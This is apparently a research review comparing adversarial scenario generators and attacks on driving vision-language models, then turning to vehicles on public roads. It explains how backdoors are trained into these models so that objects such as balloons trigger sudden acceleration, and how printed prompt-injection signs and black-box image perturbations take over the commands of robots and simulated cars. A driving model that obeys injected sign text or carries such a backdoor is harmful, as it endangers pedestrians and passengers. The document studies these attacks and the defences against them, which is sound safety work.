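Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine accident records with a language model and a search. Their system, ScenGE, starts from a sentence about a harmless scene, such as a car driving across a corner, and makes it dangerous in seven steps:

1. Software retrieves relevant entries from a small library of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 of NHTSA's pre-crash scenarios.
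2. A language model, QwQ-32B, reads them and adds one road user who behaves dangerously. It describes that road user's type, position and behaviour, along with the road and the traffic light.
3. Software puts the description into a template in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes, and the CARLA simulator runs it.
4. CARLA adds ten background vehicles and records their paths.
5. ScenGE scores how strongly each vehicle's path relates to the paths of the car under test and the dangerous road user, and picks the top four.
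6. It adjusts 60% of each chosen path, centred on the moment with the highest score.
7. CARLA replays the whole scene with the four vehicles on their new paths.

In simplified form, the search in step 6 adjusts the path $\tau_i$ of each chosen vehicle using the sum

$$0.3\,\lVert\tau_i-\tau_{\text{car}}\rVert+0.2\,\lVert\Delta^2\tau_i\rVert^2+0.5\,h_i$$

The first term is the distance to the car under test. Reducing it leaves the car less room to swerve. The second term measures abrupt changes of motion, and $h_i$ is the vehicle's distance from the line of sight between the car and the dangerous road user. The paper says the search maximises the sum, but its description of all three terms fits only a search that minimises it.

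Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of the car and 4 metres to the side. A van 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side is on the line of sight, so $h_i$ is 0 and the van hides the pedestrian. If the van is instead 5 metres to the side, $h_i$ is 2.9 metres. But $h_i$ is also 0 for a van 30 metres ahead and 6 metres to the side, which is behind the pedestrian and hides nothing. The first term makes this placement less likely because it pulls the vans towards the car.

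### ScenGE's results

The main test used 800 scenes per method and three driving agents that had learned by trial and error and had no language model. The agents collided in 82.0% of ScenGE's scenes, compared with 75.1% for ChatScene, an earlier method that also uses a language model, and 40% to 49% for four others. The "+31.96%" in the paper's abstract is ScenGE's lead, in percentage points, over the average of the other five methods. Its lead over ChatScene, the best of the five, is 6.9 points.

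Accident records contributed little to the collision rate, which was 80.5% without them and 77.4% without the driving-test questions. Adjusting six background vehicles instead of four lowered the rate to 78.1%. Liu, Guo and colleagues suspect that too many oddly behaving vehicles made the agents drive cautiously.

Some of the crashes behind the 82% collision rate may have been impossible for any driver to avoid. Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of the scenes and rated their plausibility 4.8 out of 5, but a plausible crash can still be unavoidable. A training experiment gives better evidence that the crashes could be avoided. After one of the agents trained on ScenGE's scenes, it collided in only 3.1% of scenes on routes it hadn't seen. If those scenes were as dangerous as the ones that produced the 82% rate, a collision can be avoided in most of them.

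The researchers also tested LMDrive, the language-based driving model that ADvLM attacked in simulation.

| Scene | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 92.2% | 0.97 | 87.7 |
| One dangerous road user | 92.9% | 0.90 | 83.7 |
| With adjusted background traffic | 89.9% | 0.89 | 80.4 |

LMDrive did much better than the three agents, but the comparison is loose because the researchers redesigned the routes as sequences of instructions for LMDrive. Its average factor of 0.89 would match hitting a vehicle on a little over a quarter of the routes, given the 0.60 penalty for such a collision and assuming no other infractions. The paper reports a spread of ±5.5 for the last score, so the 3.3-point difference between the second and third rows could be chance.

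Liu, Guo and colleagues staged two scenes 15 times each on a closed road, using a real vehicle that they don't name for commercial reasons. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out of hiding in 11 of the 15 runs, and it failed to change its path for an accelerating scooter in 9 of the 15 left turns. These are serious failures at deliberately reduced speeds. But they don't report whether the vehicle used a language model, so the results aren't evidence about how language models drive.

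### Bench2ADVLM's adapter

*Bench2ADVLM*, which appeared in August 2025 and shares several researchers with ScenGE, puts models that answer only in text behind the wheel. It covers Dolphins, DriveLM, OmniDrive and EM-VLM4AD, a lightweight driving model. Their outputs range from short commands to lists of positions and free text, while CARLA needs three numbers:

$$u_t=(\text{steering},\ \text{throttle},\ \text{brake})$$

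Steering runs from −1 to 1, and the other two from 0 to 1. A general-purpose language model, called the adapter, produces these values from the driving model's text and the camera images. The researchers tried LLaVA-1.5-13B, which accepts images directly, and LLaMA-3-8B, which handles only text, so the software first turns the images into a written description. Each adapter has two modes: writing the control values freely or picking from a fixed list of settings.

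The adapter is part of the test equipment, so it and the driving model don't form a dual-system design meant for driving, even though the paper calls the driving model "fast" and the adapter "slow". The results therefore don't show how a language module and a trained planner would behave together.

It also receives the scene, so it isn't a neutral translator and could brake for a pedestrian the driving model missed, or ignore a correct warning.

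### Scenes built from the model's own answers

To create threats, the researchers question the driving model about an ordinary scene in three stages:

- perception: what is happening now
- prediction: what could influence the next few moments
- planning: what the car should do

In a hypothetical example, the model might answer that a van is parked before a crossing, that someone may be about to cross, and that the car should keep its speed. A general-purpose model combines these answers into a description of a dangerous scene, perhaps one where a child runs out from behind the van, and another tool turns the description into a simulator scene. The benchmark has 220 such scenes, based on Bench2Drive's 220 standard routes.

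The method is meant to target each driving model's own weaknesses, which fixed rules may miss. It works best for dangers that the model mentions but handles badly. If the model overlooks a danger, its answers won't include it, and the general-purpose model would have to add it. Comparing driving models would require testing them all on the same scenes, because scenes built from one model's answers may be harder for that model than for the others.

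### What the success rates mean over 220 routes

The table gives the share of routes completed without a violation, first on standard routes and then in threat scenes.

| Adapter and mode | DriveLM | Dolphins | EM-VLM4AD | OmniDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, free values | 9.09 → 7.91% | 9.09 → 7.91% | 8.18 → 7.61% | 10.72 → 10.18% |
| LLaMA, fixed list | 10.45 → 8.46% | 10.00 → 7.70% | 10.00 → 9.50% | 12.99 → 9.87% |
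| LLaVA, free values | 6.82 → 6.00% | 8.18 → 7.12% | 5.00 → 4.55% | 7.87 → 7.32% |
| LLaVA, fixed list | 5.00 → 4.35% | 2.73 → 1.99% | 5.45 → 4.96% | 5.14 → 3.60% |

The best combination succeeded on 12.99% of the standard routes, or about 29 of 220, so it failed on more than 190 even without any added threat.

Dolphins with LLaMA writing free values completed 20 of the 220 standard routes and an average of 17.4 threat scenes, a loss of 2.6 routes. The loss is small because of a floor effect. The car had already failed the other 200 routes, so threats could not lower its score on them.

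The loss looks larger as a proportion, since 2.6 out of 20 is 13%. If a good system completed 198 of the standard routes and lost the same proportion, it would fail on 26 more routes, and its success rate would fall by almost 12 points instead of 1.2. These results don't show whether that would happen, because the few routes that a weak system completes are probably the easy ones, where a threat may do less harm or more.

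The driving score gives partial credit, so it can still fall when a route has already failed. For the same Dolphins combination, it fell 21%, from 38.64 to 30.53.

### The size of the fall in driving score

The text of *Bench2ADVLM* gives the average fall in driving score as 26.1%, but the paper's tables don't support this. Across the 16 combinations, the mean score falls from 38.36 on standard routes to 33.00 in threat scenes, a drop of 5.4 points, or 14.0%. The largest fall for one combination is 26.0%, for OmniDrive with LLaMA and the fixed list, so the text may have given a figure near the worst case as the average. The newest version of the paper found in October 2026 still gives 26.1%, but the revised abstract on the project's web page omits the figure.

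The threat results have a more serious problem. Their table contains 80 averages, five measures for each of 16 combinations. Each average equals the matching standard result multiplied by a whole percentage between 70% and 95%, to within 0.01. For example, DriveLM's driving score with LLaMA and free values went from 39.41 to 30.74, and 39.41 × 0.78 is 30.74. A driving score near 40 would fit this pattern by chance less than one time in ten, yet all 16 driving scores fit it.

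Separate simulator runs shouldn't produce such a pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it. There may be an innocent reason, such as an unreported processing step. Without one, the threat results, including the 14% and the falls in success rate, are weak evidence.

The paper says that each standard result is an average of ten runs. But for DriveLM, Dolphins and EM-VLM4AD, all twelve success rates match a whole number of routes out of 220, which is typical of a single run and unlikely for an average of ten runs with varying results.

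### Failures of the driving model or of the adapter

The standard results still suggest that the driving model is not the main cause of failure, because success rates vary more with the adapter and its mode. Changing the adapter or its mode shifts a driving model's success rate by 5.0 to 7.9 points, while changing the driving model under the same adapter and mode shifts the rate by only 2.5 to 3.2. In a simple variance breakdown, the adapter and mode account for about 82% of the variance among the 16 success rates, and the driving model for about 9%.

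The result is nearly reversed for the driving score, with about 21% for the adapter and mode and 67% for the driving model. OmniDrive has the highest driving score under every adapter and mode. LLaVA with the fixed list has the lowest average success rate of the four settings, at 4.6%, but the highest average driving score, at 40.0. It also drove by far the slowest. A slow car may keep its driving score up by avoiding infractions but still not finish the route.

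The choice of driving model affects how well the car drives, but whether the car completes a route cleanly depends largely on a component that no one would install in it. A success rate from this benchmark is therefore best read as a result for the driving model and that component together.

In one of the paper's follow-up experiments, the researchers let DriveLM add a speed to its command, as in "Keep going straight with speed = 0.5" instead of "Keep going straight". With LLaMA as the adapter, the success rate on standard routes rose from 9.09% to 12.52%, or by about 7.5 routes. That gain is larger than the loss any combination suffered in the threat scenes. The result also suggests that a good part of the failure comes from vague messages between the two models, which leave the adapter to infer how fast to go.

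The routes are drivable. Hu and colleagues list a driving score of 85.94 on Bench2Drive for SimLingo, about twice the best score in *Bench2ADVLM*. SimLingo produces its own path and needs no adapter, but it also learned to drive in CARLA. A model that learned mostly from photographs of real roads may misread simulator graphics, so the unfamiliar images, as well as the adapter, could cause its failures. *ReactBench-AD* addresses this by testing each model on scenes that resemble its training data.

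Other benchmarks handle the connection to the vehicle differently. *DriveHierarchy* applies each model's chosen action directly to the car four times a second, with no second language model in between. *Language2Drive* (2026), which tests whether VLAs follow instructions, evaluates each system together with its input adapter and controller. This approach describes the result accurately but doesn't identify which part is at fault.

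A few extra runs would better separate the adapter's effect from the driving model's. Researchers could give the adapter the images with no advice, or with advice from a different scene. If the success rate stayed the same, the adapter would be driving without help from the advice. Researchers could also borrow the method of *BranchDrive*, which replays the same scene up to a fixed moment and then changes only the car's action. If they held the driving model's text constant from that moment and one adapter crashed where another stopped, they could attribute the crash to the adapter.

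### Switching adapters when the model reports a threat

The researchers noticed that LLaMA generally completes more routes, while LLaVA loses less smoothness and speed in threat scenes, so they tried switching between the two. The system queries DriveLM about whether there is a security threat ahead and selects an adapter based on the output.

| Adapter, DriveLM on standard routes | Success rate | Efficiency (relative speed) |
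|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 9.09% | 127.55 |
| LLaVA | 6.82% | 129.83 |
| Switching | 9.23% | 131.29 |

Switching raised the success rate by 0.14 percentage points over LLaMA alone, or about a third of one route out of 220. The reported variation between runs is 0.42 points, so this may not be a real gain. The paper also contradicts itself about the switching rule, first assigning risky scenes to LLaVA and then saying that the answer "yes" selects LLaMA.

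The switch is meant for threats, but the test used the standard routes, and the paper doesn't report how often DriveLM recognised a threat correctly. That rate is crucial because the switch relies on DriveLM's own judgement. If DriveLM misses a danger, the system uses the adapter for safe scenes. An attacker who could change DriveLM's answer could therefore choose the adapter, much as an attack on AdaDrive's switch could keep its language model turned off.

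### Lane following with small vehicles

*Bench2ADVLM* also connects the driving models to two small robotic vehicles, Jetbot and LIMO, on a model road layout. A server runs the driving model and the adapter. The vehicle carries out each command for half a second, then takes a new picture and sends it to the server. The task was to follow a lane without crossing the boundary lines or hitting an obstacle. These tests included no attacks or threat scenes.

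OmniDrive completed 82% of runs on Jetbot and 86% on LIMO, and EM-VLM4AD completed 60% on both. DriveLM completed 46% and 42%, and Dolphins 34% and 30%. The paper's text mentions three runs per route, but its table reports successes out of ten. The project page lists three physical vehicles but describes only these two. The routes were simple, which probably explains why the models did so much better here than in CARLA. Dolphins still failed about two thirds of its runs, even though no threats were present.

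## Attacks on small physical vehicles

Researchers have also attacked driving models on small robots like the ones in Bench2ADVLM. They print a patch or a sign, place it in the scene and record it with the robot's camera. In some studies the robot acts on the model's mistaken answer, while in others the researchers only read the answer. The headline figures don't always make clear which kind of test was run.

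### What printing and distance change

A digital patch reaches the model in exactly the colours the attacker computed, but a printer can't reproduce all of those colours. Paper also reflects the light around it, and a lens loses fine detail. A moving camera blurs the patch and records it at a different size and angle in every frame. Guo and colleagues prepared for such changes by computing their patches over random rotations, shifts and brightness levels.

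*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes printed patches on a real speed-limit sign, photographed from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four standard sign classifiers, which are not language models, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The photographs test the effect of distance only in part, because a car at 15 m/s covers that range in a quarter of a second and would have to react to the sign long before reaching that range.

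### What a small robot lacks

The most obvious difference between small robots and cars is speed. A slow robot can recover from a mistake that a car would have no room to correct. A robot that travels at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² stops within about 6 centimetres, while the car in the crossing example needs 19 metres. If commands arrive every half second, the robot moves 25 centimetres between commands and the car moves 7.5 metres.

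A small track also makes an attack sign look bigger to the camera. How wide a sign looks depends roughly on its width divided by its distance. In Han and colleagues' slowdown test, an A3 sheet 1.9 metres from the camera looks as wide as a 4.4-metre poster would at 20 metres.

A road car may also have several cameras, radar and an emergency brake that works independently of the driving model. None of the robot studies below describes a separate system that could overrule the model. The robots' low speed probably makes an attack look less dangerous than it would be on a road, while the large signs and the missing emergency brake make it look more dangerous. Results from these robots therefore can't be converted to road cars by a simple factor.

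### An early backdoor set off by everyday objects

In the first of these studies, *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that ordinary objects trigger. They didn't use a robot. They assume the attacker is an outside supplier that provides a car company's language model.

The trigger was a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose or a fire hydrant. The planted response was either "brake suddenly" or "accelerate suddenly". To build the training data, the researchers used image-editing software to add the object to 3,000 recorded nuScenes images, and a language model to rewrite the normal answer around the planted action. They then trained on each edited image together with its original, using the loss

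$$-\alpha\sum\log p(\text{planted answer}\mid\text{edited image})-(1-\alpha)\sum\log p(\text{normal answer}\mid\text{original image})$$

The second term keeps the backdoor hidden. When the researchers left out the original images, a model with the football trigger also gave the planted answer on every clean image.

With both terms, LLaVA-1.5 gave the planted answer on 58% to 90% of test images with an edited-in object, and MiniGPT-4 on 57% to 79%. On clean images the rate was at most 3.7%, or about one image in 27. Even so, errors at that rate would probably draw attention quickly in a moving car.

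For the physical test, Ni and colleagues used photographs they had taken or found online: 25 with a traffic cone, 25 with a football and 100 of people holding a balloon. With the balloon as trigger, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of cases, compared with 89.5% for edited-in balloons. Across combinations of object and response, the attack's success rate on real photographs ranged from 65% to 92%, and at least one combination did clearly worse than on edited images. Everyday objects may still have an advantage over computed patches, because the model already recognises a balloon from many angles, while a patch depends on details that printing can destroy.

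Ni and colleagues describe a system in which a conventional planner turns the model's decision into motion, but they didn't include a planner or drive a vehicle in this study. They therefore didn't test whether a planner would accept "accelerate suddenly" with a pedestrian ahead.

### CHAI: searching for a sign's words and appearance

A printed-text attack needs no access to the training data. The 2024 typographic study had already shown that words pasted into an image can mislead driving models. In *CHAI* (2025, revised 2026), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues searched for signs that would change the command a model gives.

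Burbano and colleagues' attack is black-box, but the attacker knows the task and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They say that such prompts often leak or appear in product documentation. The attacker can put up a sign but can't tamper with the vehicle or its software.

In slightly simplified notation, the search looks for the sign *π* that works on the most images:

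$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i\big]$$

Here $I_i$ is one of *n* images, *g* pastes the sign into it, *p* is the system prompt and $y_i$ is the command the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model *f* gives that command and 0 if it doesn't. The formula sums over *n* images because the attacker doesn't know exactly which image the vehicle will take.

The search has two stages. In the first, another language model proposes short phrases and uses the target's responses to propose more, until it has a small list, which the researchers limited to ten phrases to save queries. In the second, an optimiser chooses a phrase and its colours together. It samples many signs, keeps the most successful ones and samples more like them. If six of the ten best signs share a phrase, for example, that phrase might make up 60% of the next round.

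The paper's introduction also lists font, size and placement among the things CHAI refines, but the search in the driving experiments covered only the phrase, letter colour and background colour.

Signs optimised over several images work better when the scene changes. In a separate test in which a drone had to choose a rooftop, signs made for one image each succeeded in 84% of cases on those images but in 48% on new ones. A single sign made for many images succeeded in 73% of cases on those images and 71% on new ones.

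### CHAI and the DriveLM questions

The best-known driving result is a success rate of 81.8% on "DriveLM", achieved against GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues put DriveLM's list of questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, which then chose a manoeuvre based on six nuScenes images. They did not test the trained DriveLM model that ADvLM attacked. UC Santa Cruz's own account, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, describes the result as success "on driverless cars", which greatly overstates a test of a general-purpose model answering questions about recorded images.

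The signs worked just as well on pictures that the search had not used:

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign → sign | InternVL, no sign → sign |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLM questions, new images | 2.1 → 81.9% | 33.1 → 51.3% |
| Robot's view, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 → 87.8% | 17.4 → 54.3% |
| Robot's view, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3 → 92.5% | 17.4 → 42.1% |

Each figure is the share of cases in which the model gave the attacker's command. GPT-4o almost never did so without a sign, so the sign's effect on it is very clear. On the DriveLM questions, InternVL gave the command a third of the time without a sign. The sign added only 18 points, and the reported spread on each of those two figures is about 15 points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be easier to mislead here because it reads text in images better.

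Wording and colour both contributed to the attack's success. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, optimising the colours without choosing among the listed phrases succeeded against GPT-4o in 58% of cases. The listed phrases in plain colours succeeded in 66%, and the full search succeeded in 84%.

In one example, the sign made GPT-4o recommend a turn towards people on a crossing, although the model still identified the pedestrians, vehicles and signals in its other answers. In another, the attacker's sign overrode a genuine stop sign. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked. These are single demonstrations, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

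### What counted as success on the CHAI robot

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues used a small car from the Berkeley Autonomous Race Car project, with one camera at the front. They parked a second robot in its way, so that the correct command was "stop". They computed a separate sign for each model using photographs of the setting, then printed the signs and placed them on or beside the second robot. The lighting and positions varied, and the pictures had ordinary camera distortion.

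The paper defines an attack as successful if the model's command makes the car move forward and collide. In the evaluation it describes, however, the researchers took photographs from the robot's position with and without the sign, gave them to the model, and counted how often the answer was to proceed. The figures of 87.8% and 92.5% are therefore rates of changed text commands. The university's account mentions the car driving by itself through the halls of a building and the AI "crashing into another vehicle", so the car may well have moved in some trials. Neither source gives a number of collisions.

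The difference matters because the robot makes many decisions as it approaches an obstacle. Suppose it makes ten, each with an independent 87.8% chance of being wrong. All ten would be wrong in only about 27% of approaches. If a single "stop" ends the run, the robot usually avoids a collision. If it only pauses until the next picture, it will almost always reach the obstacle. The rule isn't in the paper, so the collision rate could be far below or slightly above the published figure. Real errors also aren't independent, since neighbouring pictures look alike.

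GPT-4o's output alone determined whether the robot should stop, and Burbano and colleagues describe no distance sensor, second model or planner that could have blocked its command. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation identified the obstacle and mentioned a possible collision, but the output still told the robot to proceed because of the sign. A program that compared the command with that warning could have stopped the robot.

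The tests also lacked a sign with neutral text. The clean photographs had no sign, so a small part of the effect might come from adding an object to the scene. This is unlikely to explain most of the effect, since the choice of phrase made a large difference in the results on recorded images.

In the one closed-loop result the paper reports, a sign diverted a simulated drone in 92% of runs as it chose a rooftop. This figure shouldn't be read as evidence about the robotic car.

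A later attack needs even less knowledge. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can't query the deployed system and doesn't know the user's instruction. The attacker chooses printed text offline, then looks for a place where the model is likely to attend to it. The researchers report success in over 80% of cases on a camera-equipped ground vehicle, despite motion blur and changes in distance, text angle and light. They define the attacker's goal as a false output from the model, so this figure too is easiest to read as a rate of wrong answers.

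### CAD: a false story about the scene

The clearest evidence of changed motion comes from CAD, a different kind of attack that computes a perturbation without querying the target or having any other access to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on ADvLM, introduced it in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*.

CAD starts from the false decision it is meant to cause and works backwards. In an invented example, that decision is to maintain speed. GPT-4o then supplies a prediction that would justify the decision (nobody is about to cross) and an observation that would justify the prediction (the crossing is empty). The idea is that a driving model which reasons from perception to prediction to planning might correct a single odd detail, but will find nothing to correct when the false observation, prediction and decision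 all agree.

CLIP, which can compare pictures with sentences, serves as the surrogate. CAD changes the image to reduce a sum that simplifies to

$$0.75\,\big(1-\cos(v',s)\big)+0.05\,\big(\cos(v',d_1)-\cos(v',d_2)\big)+0.75\,\cos(v',v)$$

where *v* and *v′* are CLIP's features for the clean and altered images, and *s* its features for the false story. The first term pulls the image towards the story, and the last pushes it away from its original meaning.

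The middle term uses two sentences, one calling the scene safe and the other calling it unsafe. The sentence that fits the clean image better is $d_1$, and the other is $d_2$. The term therefore aims to make a dangerous scene look safe to the model, which an attacker would want at an occupied crossing. It also aims to make a safe scene look dangerous, which may only make the car brake needlessly. Wang and colleagues report that removing this term weakened the attack by 14% on average, a surprisingly large effect for a term with a weight of 0.05. Removing the false story weakened it by 20%.

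### CAD on recorded images and in simulation

On recorded images, CAD reduced Dolphins' overall score from 44.88 to 34.67, DriveLM's from 53.55 to 46.32 and GPT-4o's from 47.61 to 33.90. It lowered each model's score more than any of the ten other methods, including noise transferred from ADvLM. Across six models, the average drop was 19.6% of the clean score. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also wrote the false stories and graded some of the answers.

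DriveLM's accuracy was 70.00% both before and under the CAD attack, and every other attack left it at either 70.00% or 71.43%. Its drop in performance came almost entirely from a matching score and from measures of the longer text answers. CAD clearly changed what DriveLM wrote, but there is little sign in these results that it made more of the model's checkable answers wrong.

The results suggest that the attack transfers to Dolphins at most partly because the model's image encoder is related to CLIP. Using BLIP as the surrogate lowered Dolphins' score almost as much as using CLIP did, to 34.74, while two other surrogates were noticeably less effective.

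In CARLA, Wang and colleagues altered LMDrive's camera images once every 50 frames and averaged three sets of runs:

| Measure | Clean | Under CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 49.29 | 39.99 |
| Route completion | 59.32% | 54.59% |
| Infraction factor | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The driving score fell by 9.3 points, or 19% of its clean value. Route completion fell by less than the 6.7-point spread among the clean runs, so most of the effect that can be trusted is in the infractions. In one pair of runs at the same place, the car went straight with clean images but turned off the road and into a fence when the images were attacked. The paper doesn't report collision counts for the full set.

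### CAD on JetBot and LIMO

In the physical test, Dolphins drove a JetBot and a LIMO along a road on a hand-built track. Dolphins wrote commands such as "Keep going straight". LLaMA acted as an adapter, as in Bench2ADVLM, and turned the commands into wheel speeds and steering angles for each robot. Neither model had extra training for the task.

The researchers photographed a model stop sign and a second LIMO on the track, computed patches for those pictures, and attached the printed patches to the two objects. They set no limit on how visible the patterns could be. Each robot drove three routes, three times with the patches and three times without, for a total of 36 runs. A run succeeded if the robot completed its route without a collision.

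| Robot | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| LIMO | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Both | 13 of 18 (72.22%) | 2 of 18 (11.11%) |

In the abstract, route completion "drops by 61.11%", which is a fall in percentage points. The robots completed 11 fewer runs out of 18, a fall of 84.6% relative to the clean rate.

Each condition had only eighteen runs, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. If the patches had no effect and the runs were independent, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. Because the runs shared routes and patches, the result is much better supported for this track than for any other.

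The clean completion rate also depends heavily on the set-up. Dolphins completed 72% of its clean runs here, but only about a third in Bench2ADVLM, which used the same two kinds of robot. There was also no test with a random pattern, so part of the drop under attack could come from having bright paper on the objects the robot had to recognise, whatever was printed on it.

Wang and colleagues show two failures in detail. A LIMO drove straight into the patched vehicle, and a JetBot went past the patched stop sign. They don't say how many of the other 14 failed runs ended in a collision and how many ended when the robot left its route or got stuck.

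The size of the patches limits how far the result applies to real roads. They started at 12% of the picture's size, which could mean area or side length. A patch as wide as a full-size stop sign, about 75 centimetres, would fill that much of a 60-degree camera's picture only within about 2.5 metres (area) or 5 metres (side length). At either distance, a car travelling at 15 m/s would be far too close to stop.

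A digital test by the same group gives some idea of how well smaller patches work. The group placed patches at random on 140 traffic-sign pictures and asked Dolphins what the car should do. Its score fell from 56.56 to 54.17 when the patch was 10% of the picture's side length, and to 46.54 at 25%. The 10% patch had a fairly small effect even though the sign took up much more of the picture than it would from a car.

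### Which parts of the chain were real

The physical studies differ in how much of the process from camera input to vehicle motion they test. ADvLM added its noise digitally, but its robot test belongs in the comparison because it measured the robot's motion.

| Study | How the attack reached the model | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Photographs of real objects | Text answers |
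| Zhang and colleagues (ADvLM) | Noise inserted into a moving robot's images | Runs in which the robot left its route |
| Burbano and colleagues (CHAI) | Printed signs, seen from the robot's position | Text commands |
| Han and colleagues | Printed text, seen by a stationary robot's camera | Time taken to answer |
| Wang and colleagues (CAD) | Printed patches, seen by a moving robot's camera | Routes completed without a collision |

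CAD is the only one of these attacks tested with a real printed object, camera, model decision and vehicle motion, and in which the researchers counted what the vehicle did. CHAI has a higher success rate on GPT-4o, but that rate is the share of commands changed (88%), which is measured before the vehicle moves. CAD's result is the number of runs spoiled (11 of 18), so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

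None of the robots had a planner with its own view of the scene, so these tests don't show whether a dual-system design would have blocked the false commands. Wang and colleagues report that both robots in the CAD test carried radar, which could have allowed a first test of this, but the driving pipeline they describe runs only from Dolphins to LLaMA to the wheels. A simple rule that stopped the wheels whenever the radar detected something close ahead might have kept the LIMO from hitting the other vehicle. It would not have made the JetBot obey the stop sign, because a roadside sign is not an obstacle.

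## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Unlike the small robots, some cars on public roads have a second system that can override a bad command. A few companies now say they also use a vision-language model in these cars. They describe these designs only in outline, and the cars customers drive do not always use the announced design.

### Waymo's language model gives hints

Waymo runs taxis without a human driver. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what amounts to a dual-system design. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, processes camera data. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

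In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. The fast encoder detects room to pass, but the vision-language model sends a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such signals "hints". Like DriveVLM's developers, Waymo considers vision-language models too slow and too weak at spatial reasoning to drive alone.

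Waymo's largest models don't fit in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to imitate them and gives the onboard system the same structure. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* treats the 2025 post as describing the commercial fleet. That seems right, but neither post reports how often the onboard language model runs or how far a hint can move the path. A 2026 slide from Waymo lists embeddings, meanings, rationales and text tokens among the model's outputs. If the decoder uses the embeddings, a person reading only the text would miss part of what the decoder receives, as with Senna-2.

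The hint about the fire makes the car more cautious. Waymo's other example, a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision, could require less caution, since an officer may wave a car through a red light. A system that follows such gestures can't ignore all advice that is less cautious than its own plan.

### Li Auto went from two models to one

In July 2024, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto presented a dual-system design that paired an end-to-end driving model with a vision-language model. A company vice president called it the first in the industry to run both systems in the car, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto sets up dedicated unit for end-to-end smart driving large model* (2024). Gabriella (2024) reports in *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA* that Li Auto sent the design that October as a software update to owners of five car models with its AD Max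 driving system.

Li Auto has since moved to a VLA, which it says is standard on its i8 and i6 cars. Deliveries of the two began in August and September 2025. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that a newer version, MACH VLA, went into production cars in the first half of 2026. MACH VLA merges perception, prediction and planning into one model and combines lidar with camera data at the encoding stage.

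A dual-system design has reached ordinary customers, but its maker now promotes a single model instead. This matters for attacks because the two models in the older design could disagree. Lidar may still help MACH VLA resist an altered image, but only if the model was trained to rely on the lidar when it conflicts with the image.

Li Auto delivered 193,472 vehicles in those six months. The announcement doesn't give a separate count of vehicles with a VLA.

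### Alpamayo in announcements and in cars

*First Nvidia AI-powered Mercedes self-driving car to hit roads in Q1* (Chea, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would feature Alpamayo, with a US release by March. NVIDIA said in its own announcement about the CLA that it expected the driving system on US roads by the end of the year. The announcement describes a Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise, and mentions "end-to-end" AI without naming Alpamayo. These statements don't establish that a customer's CLA runs a VLA.

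Other uses are clearly plans. NVIDIA says Alpamayo is the core of a Mercedes S-Class version built for Level 4, where the car drives itself under set conditions without supervision. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* that the two companies extended their agreement on 16 October and still list Level 4 as a development objective. Mercedes has not said when the new functions will reach production cars, according to Finance.ua's *Mercedes та Nvidia створять ШІ для безпілотних авто*. A week later, Potter wrote in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of six European projects using NVIDIA's hardware was yet running as a full commercial service.

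The Alpamayo model that Teymoorianfard and colleagues attacked is open. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* describes the first version as a model for researchers. A car might run a smaller or differently trained model. But if the two are closely related, anyone could use the open weights to compute a perturbation and try it on the car.

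### Fallback and independent braking

| Company | Check or fallback it describes | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A separate AI-based layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws | Which sensor data the layer uses and how often it rejects a path |
| Li Auto | Automatic emergency braking and emergency steering | Whether either works independently of the VLA |
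| NVIDIA, for the CLA | A conventional safety system that runs alongside the learned one | When the conventional system takes over |

The Li Auto entry comes from the company's annual report for 2025, which lists the two emergency functions beside the VLA but doesn't describe how they connect to it. If emergency braking relies on the VLA's perception, it has the same weakness as a planner that shares the language model's image encoder.

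Waymo gives the most detail but leaves a similar question open. Its 2026 post calls the checking layer independent, while its 2025 post says the decoder, which receives the language model's output, also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The checking layer may have other inputs too. How much protection it gives depends on whether it would still detect the pedestrian if those signals were wrong.

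Even a fully independent check of this kind is designed only to reject paths that are illegal or risk a collision. A false hint about a fire could make the car turn around legally and safely, and the check would not reject that path. An attack that only wastes time or blocks a street could therefore get through.

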